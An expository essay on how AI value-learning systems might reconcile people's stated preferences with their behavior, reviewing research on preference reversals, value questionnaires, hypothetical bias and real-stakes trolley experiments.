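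People could have a single ranking of bets even if one way of asking about it gives consistently biased answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and lowering it too little to account for the odds. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic reports a later study that attributed nearly two-thirds of reversals to prices that were too high for the riskier bet. But "too high" here means only that people preferred that sum to the bet when they chose between them directly, which doesn't show that the direct choice is the one to trust.

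According to Slovic, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott drew up 13 possible objections to the evidence for preference reversals. One was that participants might behave oddly because psychologists were running the study. Grether and Plott still found reversals. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The participants in those markets may have discovered what they wanted, or they may have learned a rule for avoiding penalties.

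Reversals also occur when broader values are at stake. Slovic describes an experiment in which people compared cleaner air with a better computer. They tended to choose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% showed this reversal. The researchers' explanation was that choosing makes people look for good reasons, which favor clean air, whereas setting a price makes them think of what computers cost. A system that learned from the choices would therefore give the environment a higher priority than one that learned from the prices.

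### The inner rational agent

Many economists respond to such inconsistencies by trying to work out what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this approach assumes a rational agent inside each person, whose consistent preferences are hidden by ordinary human psychology.

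In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference is hard to justify, but we can't tell from that whether the first figure is too high or the second too low.

Infante and colleagues test whether better reasoning would settle such cases by imagining Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria, whichever is displayed more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings, but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all the information ever published. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't determine which is better overall, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is displayed more prominently. Correcting all of Joe's errors may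 therefore leave him with no fixed preference between cake and fruit.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same amount of energy. Their argument concerns choices where each option is better in its own way. A defender of true preferences could reply that such preferences may depend on context, so that Joe really does prefer whatever is in front of him. But then a system couldn't assume that his preference at one counter holds at the next, and it would have to ask again whenever the context changed.

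### Values with no common scale

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion by asking where preferences come from. In their model, a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other as far as possible, and then decides. The weighing depends on the situation and sometimes fails. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom.

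Someone who can't compare staying in one country with moving to another is not indifferent between them. If the two lives were exactly equal in value, an extra $100 a year in the second country would make moving better. For most people facing this choice, the extra money wouldn't decide it. A system that recorded "doesn't mind" could then choose for them, when it should leave the decision to them.

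Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that a good assistant recognizes such choices, helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't claim to know which option is best. But they don't object to using a single reward function for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning travel, where people readily trade one value against another. Alice can probably say what an hour is worth to her once she sees the four flights, but Ines may find it much harder to say how many family dinners a promotion is worth.

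### What asking costs

Questions take time, and people soon tire of them. The flight example suggests that the assistant should ask only when the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than the interruption. If all four flights cost about the same, Alice's answer would hardly matter, and the assistant should book the shortest.

Better questions also make asking less of a burden. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) start with a user's profile, have a model generate questions about it, and remove the answers from the profile step by step. They then train a language model to ask questions that recover the missing information, and report that its questions are significantly better. However, this training rewards the model for recovering preferences already in a profile, so it doesn't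 prepare the model for people who haven't made up their minds.

A less obvious drawback is that people may check a system's work less carefully after answering its questions. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. In two of the three tasks, the assistant's response broke a requirement in the instructions. For instance, it might meet a participant's wish to have someone else install the lock but miss the one-week deadline.

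Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept errors in parts of the decision that a question had covered. The responses they received were tailored to their answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from that of getting a more personal response. Still, if a calendar system asks Ines about her evenings, it should make its later decisions easy for her to check.

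Leaving a conflict open works only when there is time to wait and someone to ask. Infante and colleagues discuss a method for a physician who must treat an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers were inconsistent. The physician corrects the answers for typical errors in how people handle risk, then uses the corrected preferences to choose a treatment. Infante and colleagues criticize the assumption that the patient has underlying, consistent preferences, but the physician still has to choose a treatment without asking the patient.

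### How the question shapes the answer

The mug experiment suggests that the wording of a follow-up question can change the answer. A system could ask Ines "Would you give up your evenings at work?", which frames the change as a loss, or "Would you like more free evenings?", which frames the same change as a gain.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment shows how strong an interviewer's influence can be. Fourteen students played the bets for real winnings. They made each choice and named each price three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last round. Most still showed reversals. One student chose the safer bet all three times and priced it at 400 points, but his final price for the riskier bet was 550. When interviewed afterwards, he said he was satisfied with his answers.

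The researchers could have exploited such answers. They could have sold a student the riskier bet for 550 points, let him swap it for the safer one he preferred, and bought that back for 400. He would then be 150 points poorer, and they could repeat the trades. They interviewed 11 of the students and explained the inconsistency, using this trading game when milder arguments failed. Six students changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the game, and two refused to change anything. Most resolved the conflict when it was pointed out, but the interviewer was pushing them to do so, and pushed harder when they resisted.

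If people form preferences while answering, no wording is neutral. Slovic cites a proposal that survey designers should act as architects of people's values rather than archaeologists who dig up what is already there. The designer would help people work through the relevant considerations one at a time and keep the process open to inspection. A system could show Ines both her questionnaire and her record of evenings and ask what each leaves out, without suggesting which one she should change.

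The system can also check whether the answer is stable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend asking the same question at different times, in equivalent wordings and in different orders. They study the human ratings that companies use to train language models. Some raters have no real opinion and answer only because the task requires it, while others form an opinion on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

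That figure shows that unstable answers can change what a system learns, though it doesn't prove that the remaining raters were right. Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that consistency tests miss some problems. A person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give stable answers to a question the researchers didn't intend to ask.

### One more statement

Alice's new answer is still a statement. If she was trying to impress her friends when she told them she wanted toast, she may tell her assistant the same thing for the same reason. A system that asks again and always adopts the latest answer is still trusting statements over behavior.

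The new answer is different because it can explain the conflict. Alice might say that she bought the cakes for her daughter, which would correct the system's reading of her behavior, or admit that she was showing off, which would correct its reading of her words. Researchers on the Dutch energy survey had a similar use in mind for follow-up questions, though they only simulated the answers. Alice might also say that it depends, as some language models do when researchers ask them to choose between values. The system could then ask what it depends on and learn that she wants toast on weekdays and cake on Sundays.

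If Alice had no settled preference before the question, her answer is closer to a decision than to a report. The system has a reason to follow her answer even if it is poor evidence about her past, because what she eats is hers to decide. But she may not keep to her decision. A cautious assistant would order the toast this week without permanently canceling the cake, then see what she eats. If she doesn't eat the toast, the assistant can ask her about this new conflict, though she may reasonably tire of repeated questions.

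## Whether value questionnaires predict everyday conduct

A system should take a conflict like Alice's or Ines's more seriously if people's answers usually match their conduct closely. If people nearly always acted on the value they put first on a questionnaire, a mismatch would suggest an error in one of the sources, but if the match is usually loose, a mismatch is ordinary. Psychologists have mostly studied this by asking many people to rate their values and report how often they do certain things, then checking whether those who rate a value higher also do more of the things that express it.

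### Ten values and the acts that express them

*Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) reports three studies covering all ten Schwartz values. For each value, Bardi and Schwartz chose in advance a set of everyday acts that mainly express it, such as observing traditional holidays for tradition. Participants rated the values on the Schwartz Value Survey, an older questionnaire with a scale from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of extreme importance").

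In Bardi and Schwartz's research, stimulation and tradition values were strongly related to the behaviors that express them. The relationship was moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. *Do 'good values' lead to 'good' health-behaviours?*, a later paper on young people's substance use, reports correlations above 0.62 for stimulation and tradition among the undergraduates in Bardi and Schwartz's research.

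Ines's questionnaire answers don't match how she spends her evenings when it comes to benevolence and achievement, both of which are in the group of values with the weakest link between answers and behavior. Her mismatch is therefore less surprising than if she had ranked tradition first and never joined her parents for dinner.

Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms explain the differences. In an office where everyone stays until the manager leaves, people who care little about achievement work as late as those who care a lot. Most people keep promises to friends because friends expect it. Where norms are strong, people behave much alike, and any remaining variation may have little to do with their values. Few people face much pressure to seek thrills, so people who seek them probably do so because they want to.

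Another possible explanation is that nearly everyone rates benevolence highly, which leaves little variation in the ratings. In *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, the combined score for benevolence and universalism averaged 5.13 on a six-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.63. The score for the group that includes achievement and power averaged 3.32, with a standard deviation of 0.94. This may help explain the weak result for benevolence, but not the one for achievement, where ratings vary more and norms are the better explanation.

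The correlations could also be too high, because the same person often both rates the value and reports the behavior. Someone who likes to think of herself as traditional may rate tradition highly and overestimate how often she observes holidays. If a quarter of the variation in each measure came from the same wish to look good, the two would correlate at 0.25 even if the value had no effect on behavior.

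Bardi and Schwartz also had partners or peers report how participants behaved. The link between values and behavior remained strong, so it can't be due entirely to participants reporting on both their own values and their own behavior. But partners also hear participants talk about their values, and this may influence their reports.

Some studies have measured behavior directly. PsyPost's *Homo economicus vs homo sociologicus* (2014) describes an experiment in which Tao and Au had 274 students in Hong Kong play the Dictator Game, where one player decides how much of a reward to share with another who can only accept. Ratings of benevolence, universalism, achievement and power all predicted the players' decisions, while hedonism on its own did not. The opening chapter of *Values and Behavior*, edited by Roccas and Sagiv (2017), cites similar research in which benevolence predicted how much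 people gave in a group money game and whether they volunteered to help an experimenter. These results show that the link between values and behavior is not just a product of how people describe themselves. However, players in such games are free to choose and have little else to think about, which is often not true in everyday life.

### Values that pull the other way

Schwartz arranges values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. In *Value tradeoffs propel and inhibit behavior* (2017), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues tested a version with 19 narrower values in four countries, relating people's values to how often they reported doing various things. According to *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019), the 2017 study found that values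 on one side of the circle often promote an act that values on the opposite side inhibit.

In Skimina and colleagues' data from Poland, how often people listened to or watched religious programs correlated at 0.37 with tradition and −0.25 with hedonism. How often they got drunk correlated at 0.26 with hedonism and −0.19 with valuing obedience to rules. Someone who rates tradition highly may therefore still skip church if pleasure matters even more to them.

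Some of the negative correlations may come from centering the ratings on each person's mean, since a high rating for one value then lowers the centered scores for the others. When the researchers used uncentered ratings, they found fewer.

If trade-offs matter, a system should predict behavior from the whole set of ratings. Achievement and benevolence are on opposing sides of the circle of values, so Ines's low achievement score and high benevolence score both predict few late evenings at the office. This makes her nine evenings there harder to explain by her values, and an outside cause, such as a demanding manager, more plausible.

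The link also depends on how much a person cares about the value. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, used quantile correlations, which measure a relationship separately at different points in a distribution. In a large and varied sample, values and behavior were more strongly related among people who rated a value highly than among those who rated it low. The pattern held both for acts chosen to express values and for acts constrained by circumstances, such as the share of spending that goes on clothes and shoes.

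On this evidence, a system should be able to predict Ines's conduct better from her high rating of benevolence than from her low rating of achievement. But Lee and colleagues relied on self-reported behavior, and the people most attached to a value may also be the most eager to report living by it, which could explain part of the pattern.

### Why many acts are easier to predict than one

Bardi and Schwartz looked for acts that express particular values. Skimina and colleagues instead started with an existing list of 209 activities, from washing dishes to buying stocks, and asked 703 people in Poland how often they had done each in the past year. Participants rated their values about two weeks later, which made it harder for them to match those ratings to their earlier answers about behavior.

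Most correlations between a value and a single act were weak. Only tradition and self-direction in thought (the freedom to develop one's own ideas) correlated above 0.3 with several acts. For example, self-direction in thought correlated at 0.32 with buying books. The two benevolence values had no clear link with any group of acts, but the list contained few activities at work and little cooperation or conflict between people, so few of the acts could reflect benevolence.

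When the researchers combined the ten acts most closely related to each value, the correlations rose to between 0.25 and 0.45, with an average of 0.32. Combining acts helps because many influences on a single act are temporary. A headache may keep someone from visiting a neighbor one evening, but it won't affect most other evenings that year.

Suppose each of k equally variable acts has a correlation of r with a value and c with every other act. Their sum then has a correlation with the value of

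kr / √(k + k(k − 1)c).

With r and c both at 0.2, the correlation rises as follows.

| Number of acts added up | Correlation with the value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.43 |
| No limit | 0.45 |

The gain levels off because adding up acts removes only influences that vary from one act to the next, while anything that affects every act remains in the total. A longer record of Ines's evenings would average out her headaches, but not her manager's expectations if those stay the same every week.

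Skimina and colleagues' combined figures are also somewhat too high, because they picked the ten acts with the largest correlations and then tested the sum on the same people. If none of the 209 acts were related to a value or to each other, the ten largest correlations in a sample of 703 people would still average about 0.09 by chance, and the sum of those ten acts would correlate with the value at about 0.28. Real acts are correlated with each other, as praying and going to church are, which lowers the chance figure. The results for tradition and self-direction in thought, both 0.45, are well above what chance would produce, but those near 0.25 are much less convincing.

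Unstable questionnaire scores explain only part of the weak correlation between stated values and behavior. In the Italian research, scores for broad groups of values correlated between 0.71 and 0.78 across two rounds of the survey. If we treat 0.75 as their reliability, perfectly reliable scores would raise an observed correlation of 0.30 with behavior only to 0.30 / √0.75, or about 0.35.

### From a general principle to a particular act

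van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022), in *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, describe four stages that a general moral value has to pass through before it affects what someone does. The person must notice that the value is at stake, which they won't if they don't realize that an action breaks a promise. They must then judge what the value requires. Care for others might lead one person to speed while driving their mother to the hospital, and another to keep to the limit so as not to injure anyone. The person must also intend to follow that judgment, despite being in a hurry or wanting to fit in. Finally, they have to carry it out, which fatigue or unexpected obstacles may prevent.

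Small losses at each stage add up. If a value independently got through each of the four stages 80% of the time, it would affect the act only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). But van den Berg and colleagues acknowledge that the stages can happen at the same time and influence each other.

A review of earlier research found correlations no higher than 0.2 to 0.3 between general moral values and specific moral behavior. Squaring these figures shows that values account for at most 4% to 9% of the variation in behavior. If both measures follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.3, someone in the top half on the value has about a 60% chance of being in the top half on the behavior, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

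The researchers then ran three studies of their own in the Netherlands, all using self-reported behavior. They tested whether general moral values predicted volunteering and unpaid care among 2,320 people, following COVID-19 rules among 1,396, and eating meat and meat substitutes among 2,379. The general values predicted behavior poorly in all three. In the meat study, the researchers also asked moral questions specifically about animals, and the answers predicted what people ate somewhat better.

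Specific questions help predict conduct because respondents have to partly apply the value in order to answer. A person who rates care for others highly may not count chickens among those others. Their answer to a question about animals settles this, and it may also reflect how much they are willing to give up for animals.

A stronger correlation doesn't prove that the value caused the behavior. Participants answered the questions about animals a month after reporting how often they ate chicken. Those who ate a lot of it may have played down the moral importance of animals to justify their habit. van den Berg and colleagues discuss this rationalization and cite evidence that behavior can influence values as well as the reverse.

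Questions about behavior can be too general as well. The researchers contrast donating to charity with a statement such as "I try to help others". Someone who rates benevolence highly and then agrees with that statement has described their self-image twice. High correlations between general values and general descriptions of behavior may therefore be little help in predicting whether someone will help a neighbor mend a fence.

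### Asking people what they are doing now

Asking people about the past year relies on their memory. In their second study, Skimina and colleagues had 374 people in Poland install a phone app that prompted them seven times a day for a week. At each prompt, participants described in their own words what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and rated how important each of nine values had been to them during the activity, such as enjoying themselves or helping people they cared about.

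The researchers measured value states, their term for how much a value matters to someone in a particular situation. A general questionnaire measures value traits, or how much a value matters to someone overall. Someone with a strong benevolence trait is especially sensitive to situations that call for benevolence, but doesn't act benevolently all the time.

Skimina and colleagues found meaningful links between value states and activities. This is evidence that people can connect what they are doing with values, but not that general value ratings predict conduct, because the researchers compared activities with ratings of those same activities. Participants also reported both themselves, and may have thought of a fitting value only when the app asked.

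The app also asked whether each activity was the participant's own choice or imposed by someone else or by circumstances. Of 13,873 reported activities, participants called 4,254 (31%) imposed. The researchers left these out because they assumed that imposed activities don't reflect a person's true values. But participants may have been able to refuse some of the activities they called imposed.

### Comparing people and ranking one person's values

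All the correlations between values and behavior in these questionnaire studies compare people with one another. They show whether people who rate benevolence higher than others do also act more benevolently. A value-learning system needs evidence about whether the value a person puts first is also the one that person acts on most, which these correlations don't provide.

Suppose three people rate two values, and an observer counts the acts that express each.

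| Person | Benevolence rating | Benevolent acts | Power rating | Power-seeking acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Carla | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The correlation between ratings and acts is 1 for both values, yet all three people rate benevolence above power and act on power more often. The questionnaire therefore predicts which people act more benevolently than others, but not which of the two values each person acts on more often.

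Each person's behavior can also match their own ranking when both correlations are −1, as would happen if the three people performed 6, 5 and 4 benevolent acts and 3, 2 and 1 power-seeking acts. Strong positive correlations across people are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement within a person.

Centering the ratings doesn't solve the problem. Ana, Ben and Carla all have centered scores of +1.5 for benevolence and −1.5 for power, so their scores don't differ and can't correlate with anything. To find the conflict, an analyst has to compare the order of each person's ratings with the order of that person's acts, as in Ines's rank correlation of −0.8.

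This distinction matters because people rank values so similarly. In another chapter of the book edited by Roccas and Sagiv, Jan Cieciuch notes that benevolence and self-direction rank at the top in most countries. He says the world is obviously not full of kind and independent people, as those rankings might suggest, but that individual differences in values still correlate with individual differences in behavior. This supports using the questionnaire to tell people apart, but doesn't explain why people aren't kinder when so many of them put benevolence first.

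Part of the reason may be that people describe their ideals when they answer. Roccas and Sagiv report that people see their values as closer to their ideal self than their personality traits are, and have almost no wish to change their values. A questionnaire could therefore measure people's sincere ideals but not how they balance them against other things in practice.

Counts of acts may instead be a poor measure of priorities. Suppose Ana had only two chances to help someone and took one, but had 20 chances to gain influence and took four. She acted on benevolence 50% of the time and on power 20% of the time, which matches her ratings. Skimina and colleagues mention that some researchers ask how often people do something relative to their opportunities. But people partly choose their opportunities. If Ana took her job because it offered many ways to gain influence, dividing by the number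 of chances would hide some of what she values.

Acts also differ in size. Nursing a sick friend for a month may count as one benevolent act, while each of 20 emails sent to impress a manager counts separately.

### Consequences for the four views

If Bardi and Schwartz are right about norms, behavior is least informative about benevolence, conformity, security and achievement, the values for which it matches questionnaires least. Weak correlations between general ratings and behavior therefore may not justify following behavior. A system that does follow it should give more weight to acts that the person was free not to do.

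People who trust considered statements never relied on quick ratings, and the better results for questions about animals support asking about particular decisions. But those results also show that a system would need separate questions about evenings, money and food, because it couldn't assume that an answer about one applied to the others.

A system that pools stated values and behavior should not use correlations across people to decide how reliable a person's statements are. In the table, the number of benevolent acts is always the rating minus 4, and the number of power-seeking acts is the rating plus 2. An analyst could fit both with a separate constant for each value, like the constant that corrected for commuters' wish to sound responsible. But the constants might reflect unequal opportunities or a real priority for power that the ratings miss, and the correlations can't distinguish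 these explanations because they are 1 either way. Lee and colleagues' results also count against using a single rationality parameter for all of someone's ratings, since high ratings seem more closely tied to behavior than low ones.

The fourth view needs a limit. If ordinary people's conduct is only loosely tied to their general ratings, a system that asked again about every mismatch would be asking constantly. It could save its questions for important decisions, and for values such as tradition and stimulation, where mismatches are more unusual because conduct usually follows the ratings. It could also ask about a particular evening, as Skimina and colleagues did. Ines can more easily say whether she chose to stay late on Tuesday than whether she values achievement, and the system can use her answer to decide whether to count that evening.

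## Whether people do what they say when something is at stake

Asking Ines about one particular Tuesday works better than asking her to rate achievement, but she still has nothing at stake when she answers. Economists call the resulting error hypothetical bias, and they have measured it by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they pay when the sale is real. If poor questions cause the bias, a value-learning system can ask better ones, but if the bias persists however carefully the system asks, that is a reason to trust behavior instead.

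### How much people overstate what they would pay

Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies that used the same procedure for stated and real payments. They divided the average stated amount by the average real one, so a ratio of 1 means no bias and a ratio of 2 means people said they would pay twice what they actually paid. The median ratio was 1.35, but the mean was 2.60.

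The two figures differ because a ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. The lowest in these data was 0.76 and the highest 25.08. Without the highest, the mean of the other 82 comparisons would be 2.33. Averaging ratios also exaggerates the bias. If people state double what they pay in one study and half in another, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 even though the errors are equally large in opposite directions. Several later analyses avoid this by using the logarithm of the ratio.

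A few very high answers can have the same effect within a study. Suppose ten people would each really pay $10 for a ticket. Nine say $10 and the tenth says $100. The average stated amount is $19, so the ratio of stated to real payment is 1.9, although nine of the ten answered accurately.

Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, analyzed 462 comparisons from 87 studies and found a similar pattern. The mean ratio of stated to actual values was 2.11, and the median was 1.41, so people overstated by about 40% in the typical comparison. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a working paper on the same data, puts the overstatement at a factor of two, which matches the mean. For a designer, the median is the better guide to what an ordinary question will produce, while the higher mean is a reason to expect much larger overstatements on some questions.

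Penn and Hu (2018) had more data, with 908 observations from 132 studies. Atozou and colleagues report that Penn and Hu found more overstatement for public goods, such as a nature reserve that benefits everyone, and less in studies that used any of several remedies.

Real payments are not always the better measure, though. Loomis (2014), in *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys*, notes that people may donate less than a public good is worth to them because they hope others will pay for it. People may also deliberately understate in surveys what they would pay. In a study Loomis worked on, the amounts hunters said they would pay for deer and elk licenses were about 50% below an estimate based on how license sales had responded to past prices. Hunters had a reason to give low figures if they thought high ones might lead to higher fees.

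### What better questions can fix

Atozou and colleagues' data show a large difference between studies that tried to reduce the bias and studies that didn't.

| | Comparisons | Mean ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a remedy | 291 | 2.52 | 1.58 |
| With a remedy | 171 | 1.42 | 1.08 |

In studies that used a remedy, the typical overstatement was only 8%. The remedies may not explain all of the difference, because those studies also differed in other ways. For example, they tend to be more recent, and survey methods may have improved over time.

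The simplest remedy is to warn respondents that people in earlier surveys overstated what they would pay, and to ask them to answer as if they were spending their own money. Economists call this "cheap talk". Loomis tallied eight estimates of its effect. The warning eliminated the overstatement in three, reduced it in three, had no effect in one and pushed answers below real payments in one. Some studies found that the warning works mainly on people who don't know the product well. Asking people to sign an oath to answer honestly has also worked well in a few laboratory tests.

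Another remedy is to ask people how sure they are of their answer and count only the confident ones as a "yes". Suppose 60 of 100 people say they would give $20 to a charity, but only 35 of them rate their certainty at 8 or more out of 10. If 35 of 100 people in a comparable group really give, a cutoff of 8 corrects the bias exactly. Loomis concludes that analysts can use certainty ratings to bring stated amounts down to real contributions. But they need data on real contributions to find the right cutoff, and it may not be right for the next question.

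A third approach is to give people's answers real consequences, and economists have the clearest theory of how this works. Suppose a park is worth $30 to someone, and a survey asks whether she would pay $50 for it. If her "yes" raises the chance of both getting the park and paying for it by 10 percentage points, she expects to lose 0.1 × (50 − 30) = $2 by exaggerating. Even a small chance that her answer matters gives her a reason to be honest. But if her "yes" raises the chance of getting the park by 10 points and the chance of paying by only 5, she expects to gain 0.1 × 30 − 0.05 × 50 = $0.50. Surveys about voluntary donations have this flaw, since someone can promise money to help a fund get started and then not pay. Richard Carson and Theodore Groves therefore recommend a yes-or-no vote that could affect the outcome, with a tax or other payment that everyone must make if the proposal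 passes.

Surveys of this kind have come close to the results of real votes. Loomis describes one about a Massachusetts property tax to fund open space and historic preservation. In the real vote, 53.5% were in favor, compared with 50.7% of survey respondents. Among respondents who thought the survey would have consequences, 57.4% were in favor, which is slightly further from the result. The survey predicted the vote well, but it's hard to attribute that to people believing their answers mattered.

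Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose among options than when they named an amount. They suggest that choosing makes people think about alternatives, while people naming an amount may consider only the one thing on offer.

For prices, better questions seem to remove most of the typical gap between what people say and what they do. Moral choices are a harder test because people may want to think well of themselves as well as answer accurately.

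### Money against another person's pain

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 participants £20 each and told them that another person would receive 20 electric shocks. Before each shock, participants could spend part of £1 to weaken it or the full £1 to prevent it. At the end, a random draw would multiply whatever they had left by up to ten, so they could win as much as £200. They had met the other person and felt a mild sample shock, and they watched what they believed was a live video of the shocks. In fact, the other person was working with the researchers, and the video was a recording of earlier shocks.

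A separate group of 26 people read a short description of the situation and said they would keep an average of £1.53. The participants with real money kept an average of £12.52, and every one of them kept something. Of 88 people asked to predict the result, 74% expected participants to inflict less harm when the situation was real.

The form of the question probably accounts for part of this gap. People who read the description had to say whether they would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep it. The published average and spread match what we would see if two of the 26 said they would keep everything and the other 24 said they would keep nothing. These written answers don't show that people would actually give up everything. Participants in the real version made 20 decisions on a sliding scale, so they could compromise, and they spent £7.48 on average. If every multiple from one to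 ten was equally likely, they gave up about £41 in expected winnings to reduce a stranger's pain, which doesn't suggest that they cared only about money.

In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues tested three more detailed versions in which both the money and the shocks were imaginary.

| Version | Participants | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched scenario | 63 | A longer written description |
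| Trial by trial | 18 | All 20 decisions, made on a computer |
| Near-real | 15 | Meeting the other person and feeling the sample shock |

People kept more money with each step. The amounts in the near-real and real versions did not differ significantly, though with groups of 15 and 20 the study could easily have missed a difference of £2 or £3.

This result counts against the idea that people behave selfishly only when real money is at stake. Participants in the near-real version had nothing to gain and still kept about as much as those playing for real money. FeldmanHall and colleagues argue that people given a bare description have to imagine the situation for themselves, and fall back on the rule that one shouldn't hurt others. The form of the question could also explain the difference, because the trial-by-trial version introduced the sliding scale along with the extra detail. Either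 way, better questions can bring people's statements closer to their behavior even when nothing is at stake.

### One mouse or five

In the FeldmanHall experiments, a moral rule competed with personal gain. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, studied a choice in which participants had nothing to gain. It resembles the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Each of 192 students stood in front of two cages and was told that five mice would receive a very painful shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to a single mouse in the other cage. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students read about the same choice.

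Of the students who read about it, 66% said they would press the button. In the laboratory, 84% pressed it.

All the students had also rated ten written dilemmas about sacrificing one individual to save several. Those who approved more of the sacrifice were more likely to say they would press the button, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (1 would mean no link). In the laboratory the odds ratio was 1.35, not significantly different from 1. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that responses to hypothetical dilemmas predict behavior poorly.

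Critics accepted the difference between 66% and 84% but questioned the conclusion about prediction. Evans and Brandt (2019), in *Comparing the effects of hypothetical moral preferences on real-life and hypothetical behavior*, pointed out that a significant link in one group and a nonsignificant one in another don't show that the links differ. They tested that difference directly and found that it was not significant. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, agreed that the study was too small to settle this.

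Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalyzed the data in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*. Students had rated both options in each dilemma, so Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other to see which option each student favored. This difference predicted the real choice with an odds ratio of 1.56, but the result fell just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.077). Bostyn and Roets object that subtracting loses information, because someone who approves of both options gets the same score as someone who approves of neither. Even so, the data are consistent with a modest link between what students said about the dilemmas and what they did.

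It is also unclear how much the students believed the mice would be shocked. On average they were 55% sure that no shock would come, though most felt very uncomfortable. Excluding those who were certain there would be no shock didn't change the results. Doubt shouldn't matter to a student who only wanted to minimize harm, because a shock to five mice and a shock to one mouse would seem equally doubtful. But it could make pressing the button easier for a student who objects to causing harm directly.

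An experiment with real consequences produced the opposite result. *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, by Colman, Gold and Pulford, describes their earlier study of meals for children in a Ugandan orphanage. Participants could click a switch so that one child, rather than five, lost a meal. Among British participants, 91% said they would click and 80% did. Among Chinese participants, 73% said they would but only 49% did, so the majority choice changed. The two experiments differ in many ways, including the kind of harm and whether the victims were animals or people, but together they suggest that a system can't correct all moral answers in the same direction.

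Later studies give better evidence on whether hypothetical answers predict an individual's choices. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues had 794 participants decide whether two people would receive real, painful shocks or a third person would be shocked instead. Answers to written dilemmas moderately predicted these choices, according to the paper. In an essay about the study, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest".

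Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, found a link over a much longer period. He recruited 301 people who had answered trolley dilemmas four or five years earlier and had them decide which other participants would lose a $1 bonus. People who had always chosen the smaller loss of life were about 13 percentage points more likely to always choose the smaller loss of money. The low stakes make this weak evidence about painful or costly choices, but the delay makes it unlikely that people were trying to match answers they remembered.

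Real choices can also be unstable. When Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues gave participants the same choice a second time, about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn reports that the first decision did not help predict the second. Some participants who left the pair to be shocked explained that the two at least had each other. An observer who took that choice as a refusal to cause harm would have been wrong. In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, Quinlan and Cohen (2025) similarly object to classifying people's moral reasoning by whether they act or do nothing, since people can reach either choice in several ways, including by mistake.

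### When exaggeration changes a ranking

A value-learning system often needs to know only which of two things matters more to someone. If people exaggerate everything equally, you can still tell from their statements which matters more. For example, someone who would really pay $30 for headphones and $20 to protect a wetland would overstate both amounts but still name a higher one for the headphones.

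| | Really pays | States, if both double | States, if the wetland triples and the headphones rise by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones | $30 | $60 | $36 |
| Wetland | $20 | $40 | $60 |

Doubling both amounts leaves the headphones first. In the last column the wetland comes first, because the person exaggerates an admired cause more than a private pleasure. In general, the order reverses when

(exaggeration of the wetland) / (exaggeration of the headphones) > (real value of the headphones) / (real value of the wetland).

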